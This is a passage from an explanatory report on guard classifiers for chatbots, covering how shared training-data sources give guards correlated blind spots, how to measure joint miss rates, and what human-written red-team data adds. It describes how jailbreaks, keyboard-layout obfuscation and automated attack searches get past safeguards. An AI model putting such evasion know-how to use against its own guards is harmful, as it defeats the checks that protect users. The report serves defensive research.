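# Diversifying the sources of guard training data to reduce shared blind spots

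## How does a guard inherit a blind spot from its training data?

A guard is a classifier that reads the text going into or coming out of an AI model and judges whether it breaks a safety policy. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use guards as a layer of protection separate from the main model. An input guard checks the user's message before the main model answers, and can stop a jailbreak (a prompt built to make a model ignore its safety rules). An output guard checks the reply. Some products use both because, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out, an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. Guards can err by letting harmful content through or by blocking harmless content, and developers usually have to trade one error against the other.

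Every guard makes mistakes, and adding a second guard helps only on inputs that the first misjudges and the second judges correctly. The second guard adds nothing where the two share a blind spot, meaning a class of cases that both systematically misjudge. Training data is one possible source of shared blind spots.

### How developers train a guard

Developers start with a policy, the written definitions of what the guard must flag or let through. They collect or generate examples, label each one under the policy, and fine-tune a base model (an existing pretrained language model) until its verdicts match the labels.

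For *Llama Guard* (2023), an early guard of this type, Meta took prompts about harmlessness that Anthropic had collected from people. Llama models wrote replies, some cooperating and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled the pairs under a taxonomy of risks, which gave 13,997 prompts and responses.

Fine-tuning a guard can take little compute. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe building a Russian and English guard from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Training took about five and a half hours on one graphics processor and rewarded the model only for producing the verdict word, "safe" or "unsafe", that matched the label. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are right or whether the examples cover what users will send.

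*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) covers 26 publicly available safety datasets. On several of them, a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations) scored 0.90 or more after training on only 32 labelled examples, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is probably because the words alone, in any order, are largely enough to predict the label. A guard trained on data like that could do well on it by learning which words are suspicious, then fail on a harmful request that avoids them.

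### Three ways in

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a week of affectionate text messages to an elderly neighbour. Each message asks for a slightly bigger favour, and the last one asks for her online banking login. A guard passes the request as safe. The training data could have caused this mistake in three ways.

**The training set has no example of the case.** It has many examples of fraud, but they are all phishing emails and fake invoices. The examples most similar to the neighbour request are harmless letters to friends and relatives, so the guard treats the request as harmless too.

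Oblakov and colleagues ran something close to an experiment on this. Russian typed with the keyboard set to English comes out as gibberish that a determined reader or a language model can still decode. When the team removed examples of this trick from the training data of an earlier build, the share of such harmful requests that the guard missed rose from 0.357 to 0.626. Small mismatches between training and test examples seem to matter too. At one stage the training examples swapped a handful of Cyrillic letters differently from the test examples, and the guard missed 0.675 of the harmful requests in that form. The released version misses 0.125, after the team fixed the mismatch and rebalanced the mix of obfuscated examples, though the two builds differ in other ways as well. All of these figures measure the accuracy of a single guard, so they don't show whether a different guard would have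 missed the same requests.

A dataset can also lack certain cases because an earlier guard was used to select its data. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built WildGuardMix, a public dataset that many later guards draw on. To write disguised attacks for it, they mined jailbreak tactics from logs of real conversations, using OpenAI's moderation service, itself a guard, to find suspicious messages. Any tactic that the service always missed would have been left out. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets. One had filtered his data in a similar way, first with OpenAI's service and then with Llama Guard.

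**The labeller got it wrong.** This time the training data does include the neighbour request, but the labeller, a hurried crowdworker or a language model, mistook the writer for a kind person checking in on an old lady and marked the request safe. That example teaches the guard to make the same mistake.

Random labelling errors of this kind matter less than clustered ones, because correct labels on similar examples outweigh them. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel WildGuardMix prompts on which a trained classifier was unsure (it put the chance of harm between 35% and 65%). The new labels matched the dataset's own for only 72% of the prompts, and the disagreements were concentrated among adversarial prompts, where the writer had disguised the request. In their own audit of 500 items, Rao and colleagues had found that human votes agreed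 with GPT-4's labels on prompt harm 92% of the time. Both figures can be right, since Ferrao's team deliberately chose hard cases. Some of the remaining 28% are contestable prompts rather than labelling errors, since the new annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Cruder labelling leaves a guard with more basic blind spots. *Protect* (2025) audited the public datasets it had pooled and found that many labels came from keyword tagging and ignored context. A keyword tagger would probably mark the neighbour request as safe.

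**The policy doesn't cover it.** Suppose the policy defines fraud as phishing, forged documents and stolen passwords. The neighbour hands over her login herself, so under that policy a careful labeller is right to mark the request safe.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such a gap. An AI agent that deletes emails without the user's permission breaks agent-safety rules but may fit no category in a conventional content policy. Such gaps are easy to overlook for people working within a taxonomy. Some of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed judged the diversity of their data by whether it filled every category of an existing taxonomy, which can't reveal a missing category.

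A category missing from the training data doesn't always become a blind spot. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had no dedicated training class for extremism, copyright infringement or military conflict. It still caught every harmful extremism request in a test of 110. It missed 10.9% of the harmful military-conflict requests, the same as its miss rate on cybercrime, for which it had 7,621 training rows. Some of what a guard learns about one kind of harm evidently carries over to others.

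The right fix depends on which of the three caused the miss. More examples help if nobody had written an example of the case, but they don't fix a gap in the policy if people label them under that same policy. A policy gap is also harder to notice, because if the test set is labelled under the same policy, "safe" counts as the correct answer for the neighbour request and the guard's score doesn't drop. A labeller's mistake is hidden in the same way when the same labeller also labels the test set.

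Developers have four main ways to vary where the data come from:

- Human-written red-team data are examples that people write on purpose to provoke harmful output or fool a guard, and people may think of cases that a language model wouldn't produce.
- Using several generator models means having different language models write the examples, so that a gap in one model's output need not become a gap in the dataset.
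- Live-attack data are attempts that people made against a running system, whether in ordinary use, a bug bounty or a public contest.
- Independently drafted policies come from separate teams that each define harm without copying the other's categories, so that one team's omission need not be the other's.

### What a provenance count shows

A developer can't tell whether any of this would make a dataset more varied without knowing the provenance of the existing data, meaning who or what wrote each example, who or what labelled it, and under which policy. Oblakov and colleagues give an unusually detailed account for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. They report that 5,300 of its 464,092 training rows, or 1.14%, contain text that their team generated with a language model.

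| Where the text came from | Rows | Share | Where the label came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own language models | 5,300 | 1.14% | Set before generation, by the type of example requested |
| Existing rows, mechanically obfuscated | 47,421 | 10.2% | Copied from the original row |
| Harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates | 19,398 | 4.2% | Copied from the original request |
| Rows that upstream datasets tag as synthetic, generators unnamed | about 38,000 | about 8% | Inherited from the source |
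| Everything else (public, translated and curated material) | about 354,000 | about 76% | Inherited from the source |

The last row is a subtraction, and it assumes that the other groups don't overlap.

The 1.14% figure counts only the text that Oblakov's team generated, so people did not necessarily write the rest. The obfuscated and template-wrapped rows change the surface form of older examples but keep their labels, so any labelling mistake in the original carries over to the copy. For the remaining three quarters, the team classes its sources as "real" or "synthetic", and it counts both WildGuardMix and a machine translation of it into Russian as "real". However, Rao and colleagues report that 75,380 of WildGuardMix's 86,759 training items, about 87%, are synthetic. Another 1,888 come from real conversations and 9,491 from prompts that human annotators wrote for earlier datasets. Oblakov's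 team has no breakdown by source for the final training set, so the true share of machine-written text is unknown. It is certainly well above 1.14%, since the upstream rows tagged as synthetic alone come to about 8%.

Information about where labels came from can get lost in the same way. GPT-4 checked and assigned labels for most of WildGuardMix's training data, with the human audit of 500 items as a control. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the training split as largely synthetic and GPT-4-labelled, but *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard trained on the same split, calls the labels human-annotated. Someone who read only *GLiGuard* would think that its guard had learned from human judgment.

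This problem seems to extend beyond one or two careless teams. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 practitioners and experts in responsible AI. They found that practitioners used model-written data and labels at nearly every stage of AI development, and checked them mostly by what they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing".

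### The same ancestors, again and again

Even human-written text may not be independent, because many datasets take it from the same source. Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) along with transcripts of crowdworkers trying to get AI assistants to say harmful things. The workers came from the online platforms Upwork and MTurk, and some relied on templates. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the collection at 38,961 attacks. The transcripts are distributed with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies.

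Llama Guard took its prompts from this red-team research. The first phase of data for IBM's guard, described in *Granite Guardian* (2024), paired HH-RLHF prompts with new model-written replies. Early versions of the guard then labelled more HH-RLHF data. WildGuardMix includes prompts from both Anthropic collections, and some of these prompts also make up the training set of Aegis, a safety dataset from NVIDIA. So a developer who trained one guard on WildGuardMix and another on Aegis to get two independent sources would train both on some of the same crowdworkers' prompts.

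HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data includes this material at least twice, once directly from the red-team attempts and once through WildGuardMix. The Russian translation may add a third copy. The team removed duplicates by comparing strings of text, but that method can't match an English prompt with its Russian version.

An imbalance in a dataset can carry over to datasets derived from it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audits the HH data and tests how one possible example, an imbalance in how often words for social groups appear, affects the safety of models trained on the data.

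Earlier models can also shape a dataset's labels. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), the successor to Aegis, NVIDIA used a jury of language models to label responses, and compared possible juries partly by how well their verdicts correlated with WildGuard's labels. This is a sensible quality check, but it also favours a jury that shares WildGuard's mistakes. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) then trained guards on WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, using explanations that a single model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote for the labels. *GSPR* (2025) combines the original Aegis with BeaverTails, another much-reused collection, and other datasets. A practitioner in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study complained that most of BeaverTails' harmful actions were rewordings of each other, so even a large pool can contain less variety than its size suggests.

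Public datasets define harm differently, so developers who pool them often relabel everything to a single standard. *DT-Guard* (2026) did this with a language model and several rounds of voting, and marked examples without a unanimous vote as "borderline". Mo and colleagues had three models from different companies relabel 32,460 examples from nine datasets. All three agreed on both the verdict and the category of harm for 20,133 of them, and human annotators settled the other 12,327. Relabelling makes the data consistent, and probably more accurate. It also replaces several sets of judgments with one, which removes differences between the sources that developers may have wanted to keep.

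Research on post-training data in general, which developers use to refine language models after their initial training, describes the same pattern. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) finds that datasets inherit overlapping sources and grow more alike even as they get bigger, through connections that are largely undocumented. *OpenDataArena* (2025) adds that data made entirely from scratch are scarce. Neither paper measures the effect on guards. Shared sources are a good reason to suspect shared blind spots, but confirming them requires comparing the guards' actual mistakes.

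### A better guard and a different guard

People often run together two goals here: making a guard more accurate, and making its errors differ from another guard's. Some made-up numbers show how far apart they can be. Suppose that guard A misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks and guard B also misses 100, and that 80 of these are the same attacks. A company runs both and blocks whatever either one flags, so 80 attacks get through. (If the errors were independent, it would be about 10.)

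The company now retrains B on more data, and B misses only 80 attacks. But A already caught the 20 that B newly catches, so 80 attacks still get through even though B has improved. Suppose instead that the company retrains B on data from a different source, and B still misses 100 attacks, but A misses only 30 of those. B is no more accurate than before, yet the number of attacks that get through drops from 80 to 30.

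A study can show that varied data improved a guard's average score without showing whether that guard catches attacks that another guard misses. Oblakov and colleagues rank thirty-five guards by their individual results on nineteen groups of benchmarks. The ranking is useful to a company choosing one guard, but a company choosing two would also need to know which attacks each of them missed.

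## How can shared misjudgments between guards be measured?

To find out how much protection a second guard adds, a tester can run both guards on the same set of harmful inputs and record which ones each guard misses. A company that blocks whatever either guard flags lets through only the inputs that both miss. Their share of the total is the joint miss rate. It depends on the two guards' own miss rates, p1 and p2, and on how far their misses overlap:

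joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + phi × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The product p1 × p2 is the joint miss rate if the guards' errors are independent. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient between whether guard A missed an input and whether guard B missed it, and the square root converts it back into a rate. Phi is zero when the guards err independently, positive when their misses overlap more than expected by chance, and negative when they overlap less. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this equation to analyse stacks of safeguards. The equation holds exactly for any two guards that judge the same inputs.

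Suppose each guard misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both guards miss the same attack at a rate of 0.01. If the correlation between their errors (phi) is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, more than five times as high, but the second guard still stops 45% of the attacks that the first one misses. If phi is 1, the joint miss rate is 0.10 and the second guard adds nothing.

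Phi alone can mislead. In the made-up example at the end of the previous section, guards A and B start with a phi of 0.78. Retraining B on data from a different source lowers phi to 0.22. When B is instead retrained on more data, the only additional attacks it catches are ones A already caught. This raises phi to 0.88, even though B has improved and no more attacks get through than before.

Phi also can't reach 1 when the two miss rates differ. If A misses 10% of attacks and B misses 2%, phi can't go above 0.43, even if A misses every attack B misses. A tester should therefore report the joint miss rate and both individual miss rates along with phi. The guards should also run at the same false-positive rate, because any guard can miss fewer attacks by flagging more inputs.

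If a company blocks every message that either guard flags, it will block fewer harmless messages when the guards' errors on them overlap. Two guards that each wrongly block 5% of harmless messages will together block 5% if they misjudge the same ones, and nearly 10% if they err independently. Adding a guard with different errors may therefore catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages.

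### Why separately built guards miss the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. For safety-critical systems such as flight controls, some companies had separate teams write the same program and ran the versions side by side, hoping that their bugs wouldn't coincide. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the best-known test of whether they do. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that took a vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

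*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had offered an explanation a year earlier. Teams that never communicate can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, so the probability of two tails would be 0.25 if the tosses were independent. The actual probability is 0.26, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², because the coins share a condition even though neither influences the other.

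The argument doesn't depend on the details of software, so it carries over to guards. Take one method of building a guard, meaning a particular base model, set of data sources, policy and training procedure. Two guards built by this method will still differ in whatever the method leaves to chance, such as which examples the developer samples. The difficulty of an input is the probability that a guard built this way misjudges it. The joint miss rate then follows in three steps:

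1. On one particular input with difficulty d, two separately built guards both miss with probability d × d.
2. Over all inputs, the joint miss rate is the average of d².
3. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average difficulty is just the miss rate p, so the joint miss rate is p² plus the variance of difficulty.

A variance can't be negative, so on average two guards built by the same method miss the same input at least as often as independent guards would. The rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. One guard's miss is evidence that the input is hard, so the other guard is more likely to miss it too.

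For example, let the difficulty be 0.02 on half of the inputs and 0.18 on the rest. Each guard then misses 10% of inputs overall, and both miss the same input 1.64% of the time, which is the average of 0.02² and 0.18². If their misses were independent, that rate would be 1%.

The discrepancy can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Littlewood and colleagues work through a toy case in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs. They actually do so on 0.37%, roughly a hundred times as often, because nearly all the failures fall on a few rare inputs that most programs get wrong.

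### What a different method changes

Companies can also force the versions to differ, for example by requiring different programming languages or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to cover this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each input has two difficulties, one for guards built by method A and one for guards built by method B. The joint miss rate of a mixed pair is the product of the two difficulties, averaged over inputs, which equals pA × pB plus the covariance of the difficulties. This covariance can be negative, in which case the joint miss rate is lower than pA × pB.

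Suppose method B reverses the difficulties in the example above, so that B's miss rate is 0.02 on inputs where A's is 0.18, and vice versa. Each guard still misses 10% overall, but the joint miss rate is now 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036 on every input, less than a quarter of the rate for two guards built by the same method. This is the theoretical case for training guards on data from different sources. Different data might make different inputs hard, and a second guard can then help even if it is no more accurate than the first.

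The table compares several patterns. In every row, each guard misses 10% of attacks.

| Difficulty for guard A | Difficulty for guard B | Joint miss rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 on every input | Same as A | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.02 on half, 0.18 on the rest | Same as A | 0.0164 | 0.07 |
| 1 on a tenth, 0 on the rest | Same as A | 0.1000 | 1 |
| 0.02 on half, 0.18 on the rest | Reversed | 0.0036 | −0.07 |
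| 1 on a tenth, 0 on the rest | 1 on a different tenth, 0 on the rest | 0 | −0.11 |

Mild differences in difficulty between inputs barely raise phi. Two guards built the same way will have a high phi only if there are blind spots, meaning inputs that nearly every such guard misses. Diversifying the sources of training data can therefore help most when a method has blind spots, and only a little when its errors are scattered.

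There are two reasons to be cautious about the favourable rows. Littlewood and colleagues suspect that negative covariance may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, and they expect the difficulties of real methods to be positively correlated. Also, some inputs are probably hard for every guard, whatever data it was trained on, for instance because careful people would disagree about them. Different data can only help with inputs that are hard because one team's data had gaps or errors.

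Mixing methods can help even without a complete reversal, however. Whatever the difficulties are, a mixed pair's joint miss rate can't exceed the average of the rates for two A guards and two B guards. It is lower than that average by half the mean squared difference between the two methods' difficulties. So if the two same-method pairs do equally well, a mixed pair will on average do at least as well as either.

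If the second method is much worse, the gain can disappear, as Littlewood and colleagues warn. Suppose guard A is unchanged, but B's difficulty is 0.50 on the inputs that are easy for A and 0.18 on those that are hard for A. The difficulties still run in opposite directions, and phi is negative, at about −0.09. But the joint miss rate is 0.0212, worse than the 0.0164 from building a second A guard, so a developer who picked the pair with the lowest phi would have picked the worse system.

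Littlewood and Miller's results also depend on how a system combines verdicts. If a single flag is enough to block, then other things being equal, it is best to spread the guards as evenly as possible over the available methods. A company with three data sources and five guards should split them 2-2-1, not 3-1-1. That rule doesn't carry over to a majority vote among three guards, where Littlewood and colleagues report that mixing methods can make things worse. Eckhardt and Lee also point out that adding voters to a majority vote makes a wrong verdict more likely on inputs that more than half of the versions get wrong.

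All of this concerns averages over the many guards a method could produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions rather than assume it. They also thought engineers would rarely be able to estimate difficulty, because this takes many separately written programs, which companies can't afford. That obstacle is much smaller for guards. Fine-tuning a guard as small as HiveTraceGuard-Pro takes only hours, so a developer could build ten from each data source and estimate the difficulties directly.

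The test set would also need to be large. On 1,000 attacks, joint miss rates of 0.0100 and 0.0164 mean 10 and about 16 shared misses, and counts of that size typically vary by three or four by chance. Reliably telling the two rates apart would take several thousand attacks, and even more if each guard misses only 1%.

### An attempt with seven real safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed say that nobody had measured this kind of dependence for any pair of language-model safeguards. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model that complies with harmful requests fairly easily. Only one is a guard model of the kind described so far, an 8-billion-parameter classifier. Two are probes that read the main model's activations. The other four are a filter for unlikely text, a statistical check for odd tokens, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several altered copies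 of each prompt and takes a vote. For each safeguard, they did three independent runs of an automated search for ways to make the model comply with 100 harmful requests.

A large part of their contribution is to separate three quantities that people easily confuse:

- **Same request.** The attacker adapts the wording to each safeguard, and the tester asks whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
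- **Same prompt.** Both safeguards see identical text, and the tester asks whether both fail on it. Only this quantity is the phi in the equation for the joint miss rate.
- **Whole stack.** The attacker works against all the safeguards at once, as a real attacker would.

The same-request comparison needs a baseline, because some requests succeed more easily than others regardless of the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured one by attacking the model three times with no safeguard. The lists of successful requests correlated with an average phi of 0.620 (range 0.564 to 0.658). Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to share failures, with a phi of about 0.62.

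The 15 pairs that don't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Only five exceeded the baseline of 0.620, by at most 0.026, and the typical uncertainty interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. No pair was distinguishable from the baseline. The safeguards clearly don't fail independently, but the experiment can't trace the overlap to anything that a particular pair has in common.

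Most of the overlap seems to come from the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often the unprotected model complied with each request, the average correlation among those 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The reduction was smaller in other settings, at 34% on Llama-2, which refuses more readily, and 48% on Vicuna under a second kind of attack.

Their measure of difficulty is only a rough guide to which texts are hard for a guard to classify. It counts an attack as successful only if the attack gets past the safeguard and the main model then produces something harmful, so it reflects how easily that model can be made to produce harmful output. A comparison of two guards can avoid this problem by scoring their verdicts directly.

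Two guards' failures can correlate perfectly even when neither guard blocks anything. On 800 shared prompts, the text filter and one of the probes had a phi of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts, so the outcomes for both were those of the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including a run with no safeguard, which exposes such cases.

The guard model, by contrast, let through only 3% of attacks, which left few failures to compare with those of the other six safeguards. Its low correlations with them, between 0.014 and 0.110, are therefore weak evidence that it complements them. Phi is least informative for the strongest safeguards because they fail so rarely. Under the second kind of attack, the guard model let through 19%, even though the search was about a thirtieth the size. A phi value therefore applies to a particular attack and main model, as well as to a particular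 pair of safeguards.

The study can't show whether two guards with different training data make different mistakes, because its stack has only one guard model. Its closest example of shared training data is the pair of probes, which Alotaibi and Ahmed trained on the same pool. That pair had the highest correlation, 0.646, and still had the highest, 0.268, after controlling for difficulty. However, neither probe blocked any of the prompts that the search had adapted to it, so the pair's overlap is weak evidence of how the shared data affected them.

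The design suggests how to run the missing experiment, which would compare two guards trained on different data with a baseline of guards trained on the same data in separate runs. If diversifying data sources works, the mixed pair should have a lower joint miss rate and a lower phi than the same-data pairs. The baseline needs more than one same-data pair. On Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two unprotected runs correlated at 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that. Adding a third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.304, which eight safeguard pairs exceeded.

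Their whole-stack results show why testers should use identical inputs. Without the guard model, the remaining six safeguards let through 57% of attacks. Separate tests of the six would have predicted 47%, the share of requests that beat every one. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between the assembled safeguards, but chance in the attack probably explains part of the difference. If an attack on an unprotected model succeeds 74% of the time and separate runs correlate at 0.62, two runs will both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Combining results from separate attacks can therefore make a stack look stronger than it is.

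The stack also refused 83% of a set of 100 harmless prompts. When each safeguard was tested alone, at least one of the seven refused 60% of them. Independent errors would have given 81%, so the overlap helped users by reducing false refusals. The assembled stack refused more than 60% partly because two of the safeguards change how the main model generates its answer. Two guards that only read text and return a verdict would not interact in this way.

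### Why the test data need different origins too

Each measurement so far is an average over a test set, so it can only reveal blind spots that the test set covers. Developers often hold back part of their training data for testing. When they do, the test labels contain the same labelling mistakes and policy gaps as the training labels, as in the example of the messages to an elderly neighbour. If nobody wrote a request like that one for the training set, the held-back part won't contain one either.

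Phi can be far too low if the test set omits a kind of attack that both guards miss. Suppose that two guards each miss 5% of the attacks in a test set, independently, so that phi is 0 and the joint miss rate is 0.25%. Suppose also that one in twenty real attacks resembles the neighbour request, that the test set has none of these, and that both guards miss all of them. In real use, each guard then misses just under 10% of attacks, the joint miss rate is about 5.2%, and phi is about 0.49. The share of attacks that get past both guards is about 21 times what was measured on the test set, where the guards looked independent despite their common blind spot.

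A cross-source test avoids this by using data that shares no authors, generators or policy with the training data. Such data is hard to find because many public datasets reuse the same material, and even a newly named benchmark may contain prompts from older ones.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. The results suggest how much a guard's accuracy can depend on the source of the test prompts. The new prompts mostly disguise their purpose as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% correct, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, so it did better than both on the new prompts. These scores measure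 the accuracy of individual guards, not how correlated their errors are.

Some of the drop comes from the different mix of harmless and harmful prompts in the two sets. Young's totals imply that about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that lets almost everything through scores much higher on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B is such a guard, and its overall score fell by 26 points. By a calculation from Young's figures, it caught roughly 21–22% of the harmful prompts in the public set and somewhere between 19% and 27% in the new one, which is no clear drop. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's catch rate for harmful prompts still fell from about 90% to roughly a third.

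Young suspects that drop occurred because some guards had seen the public prompts during training, but he acknowledges that he can't prove this and that the new prompts may be a different kind of text. Some of the labels are also debatable. His examples of attacks include a bereaved customer pleading for a late refund and a question about how a company would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. A guard that allows these may be sensibly following a different policy. There are only 145 new prompts, Young helped to choose the attack styles, and his table of sources adds up to 100 more prompts than the stated total. The study is good evidence that public scores can overstate how well a guard performs, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

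Young found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong, mostly role-play jailbreaks and requests framed as research. If the guards had erred independently at the miss rates he reports, there would have been about 140 such prompts, about half as many. The excess doesn't show whether common training data caused the overlap, because prompts that are hard for any guard, or that are mislabeled, would produce it too. Young doesn't publish the number of shared misses for each pair of guards, so phi can't be calculated.

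Wrong labels are a particular danger because they look like perfectly correlated errors. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of attacks independently, and 2% of the prompts labelled harmful are really harmless. Both guards rightly pass those prompts, but each one counts as a shared miss. The measured joint miss rate rises from 0.01 to about 0.03, and phi from 0 to 0.15, even though the guards share no blind spot. This is more likely in a cross-source test, since its labels come from someone else's policy. Before drawing conclusions from phi, a tester should have people reread the prompts that both guards missed and judge them under the policy the guards are meant to enforce. Even on a test of several thousand attacks, that may be only a few hundred prompts.

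## What does human-written red-team data add?

A developer who trained a first guard mostly on machine-written text might train a second on human-written attacks. This helps if the writers think of attacks that the first guard misses. Whether they do depends on who they are, what the developer asks of them, and whether they can see a guard's verdicts while they write.

### How people write attacks

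Hate-speech research offers a detailed account of the process. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, describe how they trained 20 people to write posts that would fool a classifier. The work ran in rounds:

1. A writer typed a post into a web platform, marked it as hateful or not, and saw at once whether the classifier disagreed.
2. Other members of the crew checked the label. From the second round on, three to five of them judged each new post that had fooled the classifier.
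3. Disputed posts went to an expert annotator, who made the final decision.
4. The team retrained the classifier with the new posts included, and the next round began against the new version.

In the first round, the writers relied on their own ideas. For the second, the team gave them a list of tricks from earlier research. From then on, half of the posts were small edits of other posts that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target from "black people" to "the local council". In the last two rounds, the writers found real hateful posts online and reworked them. The finished dataset has 41,255 posts, 54% of them hateful.

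The share of posts that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% to 34.3%, then 27.8% and finally 27.7%. This isn't a clean measure of progress, because the writers were getting better at the same time. In the last round, the classifier still missed 31.7% of the hateful posts. (The paper's text gives that figure for harmless posts, but its own breakdown by type of hate shows that it belongs to the hateful ones.)

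People can also write prompts from a brief, without a live model to test against. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) appear to have done this for a family of small guards that detect jailbreaks and similar attacks. Their annotators wrote the kind of borderline prompts that existing guards tend to flag wrongly.

Writing prompts against a live model can reveal a guard's confident mistakes, which other uses of human effort can miss. For one batch of human labels, *Granite Guardian* ran an early version of its guard on about 11,000 unlabelled examples. The guard flagged 409 replies as unsafe, and people checked 400 of them. Of the roughly 10,600 replies that it passed, people checked only the 600 on which it was least confident, so they would not have seen a harmful reply that it passed confidently. Someone who typed the request about the elderly neighbour into a live guard would see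 it pass, however confident the guard was.

People who write attacks against a live guard also tailor them to that particular guard. A company with two guards could have people attack guard A, then train only guard B on the successful attacks. Vidgen and colleagues retrained a single classifier on the posts written against it in each round, so their results don't show how well the two-guard approach would work.

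### Why people may or may not write something new

Generator models with safety training often refuse to write harmful text, so NVIDIA's *Aegis2.0* used Mistral-7B-v0.1, an older model that often complies with harmful requests, to write most of its replies. A developer who relies on compliant models is limited to the harmful text those models are able to write, while people can add examples of any harm they understand.

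Language models may also produce the most typical version of what a developer requests. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that simple synthetic datasets often lack structural variety and that made-up users tend to be stereotypes. A model asked for examples of fraud might produce a hundred phishing emails, while someone whose grandmother lost her savings to a friendly neighbour would probably write a different kind of example.

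Human writers also repeat themselves, however. In Vidgen and colleagues' second round, some writers reused one sentence many times and changed only the name of the group it insulted, partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit a weakness they had found. The team then banned such templates because a classifier learns them easily. Some of the crowdworkers who wrote Anthropic's red-team data also used templates.

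The classifier's performance also depended on who wrote the test posts. It did well when the same people had written the training posts, but substantially worse on posts by writers who weren't in the training set. From then on, the team took about half of each test set from such writers.

The benefit can be narrow, as the first round shows. Vidgen and colleagues scored their classifiers on a scale where 100 is perfect. Adding the first round's posts to the training data raised the score on first-round test posts from about 45 to 90, but the score stayed at about 61 on fourth-round posts and fell from 66 to 63 on third-round posts. The second round's posts transferred much better. A classifier trained on them alone scored about 75 on the fourth round's test posts, against about 70 for one trained on the fourth round's own posts. This may be partly because the later rounds all contained the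 small edits that reverse a label, and the first round had none. Even so, the instructions seem to have mattered at least as much as having people write the posts.

A small crew also makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Suppose that 20 people write 500 attacks each. Suppose also that a guard's errors on two attacks by the same writer correlate at only 0.05. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 10,000 attacks then measure the guard's miss rate about as precisely as this many independent ones:

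10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 385

That is well short of the several thousand needed to distinguish similar joint miss rates. Adding new writers would help more than collecting more attacks from the same ones.

Crews can also resemble each other. All of the annotators for *Aegis2.0* lived in the United States, as did the 18 listed for *Granite Guardian*, eight of them in Florida. In *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM Research credits much of Granite Guardian's ability to the quality of its training data and points to labellers "from diverse backgrounds". Those labellers vary in age, ethnicity and education, but IBM trained the guard on English data only. Both crews could easily miss a scam or an insult that depends on another country's customs.

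Datasets in a second language can reuse English material. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) presents a German hate-speech dataset whose annotators wrote posts to fool a classifier, as Vidgen and colleagues' writers did in English. The dataset also includes machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' posts. A German classifier trained on this dataset would therefore share some examples with an English classifier trained on Vidgen and colleagues' data, as many English guards do with each other.

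### Labelling is not the same as writing

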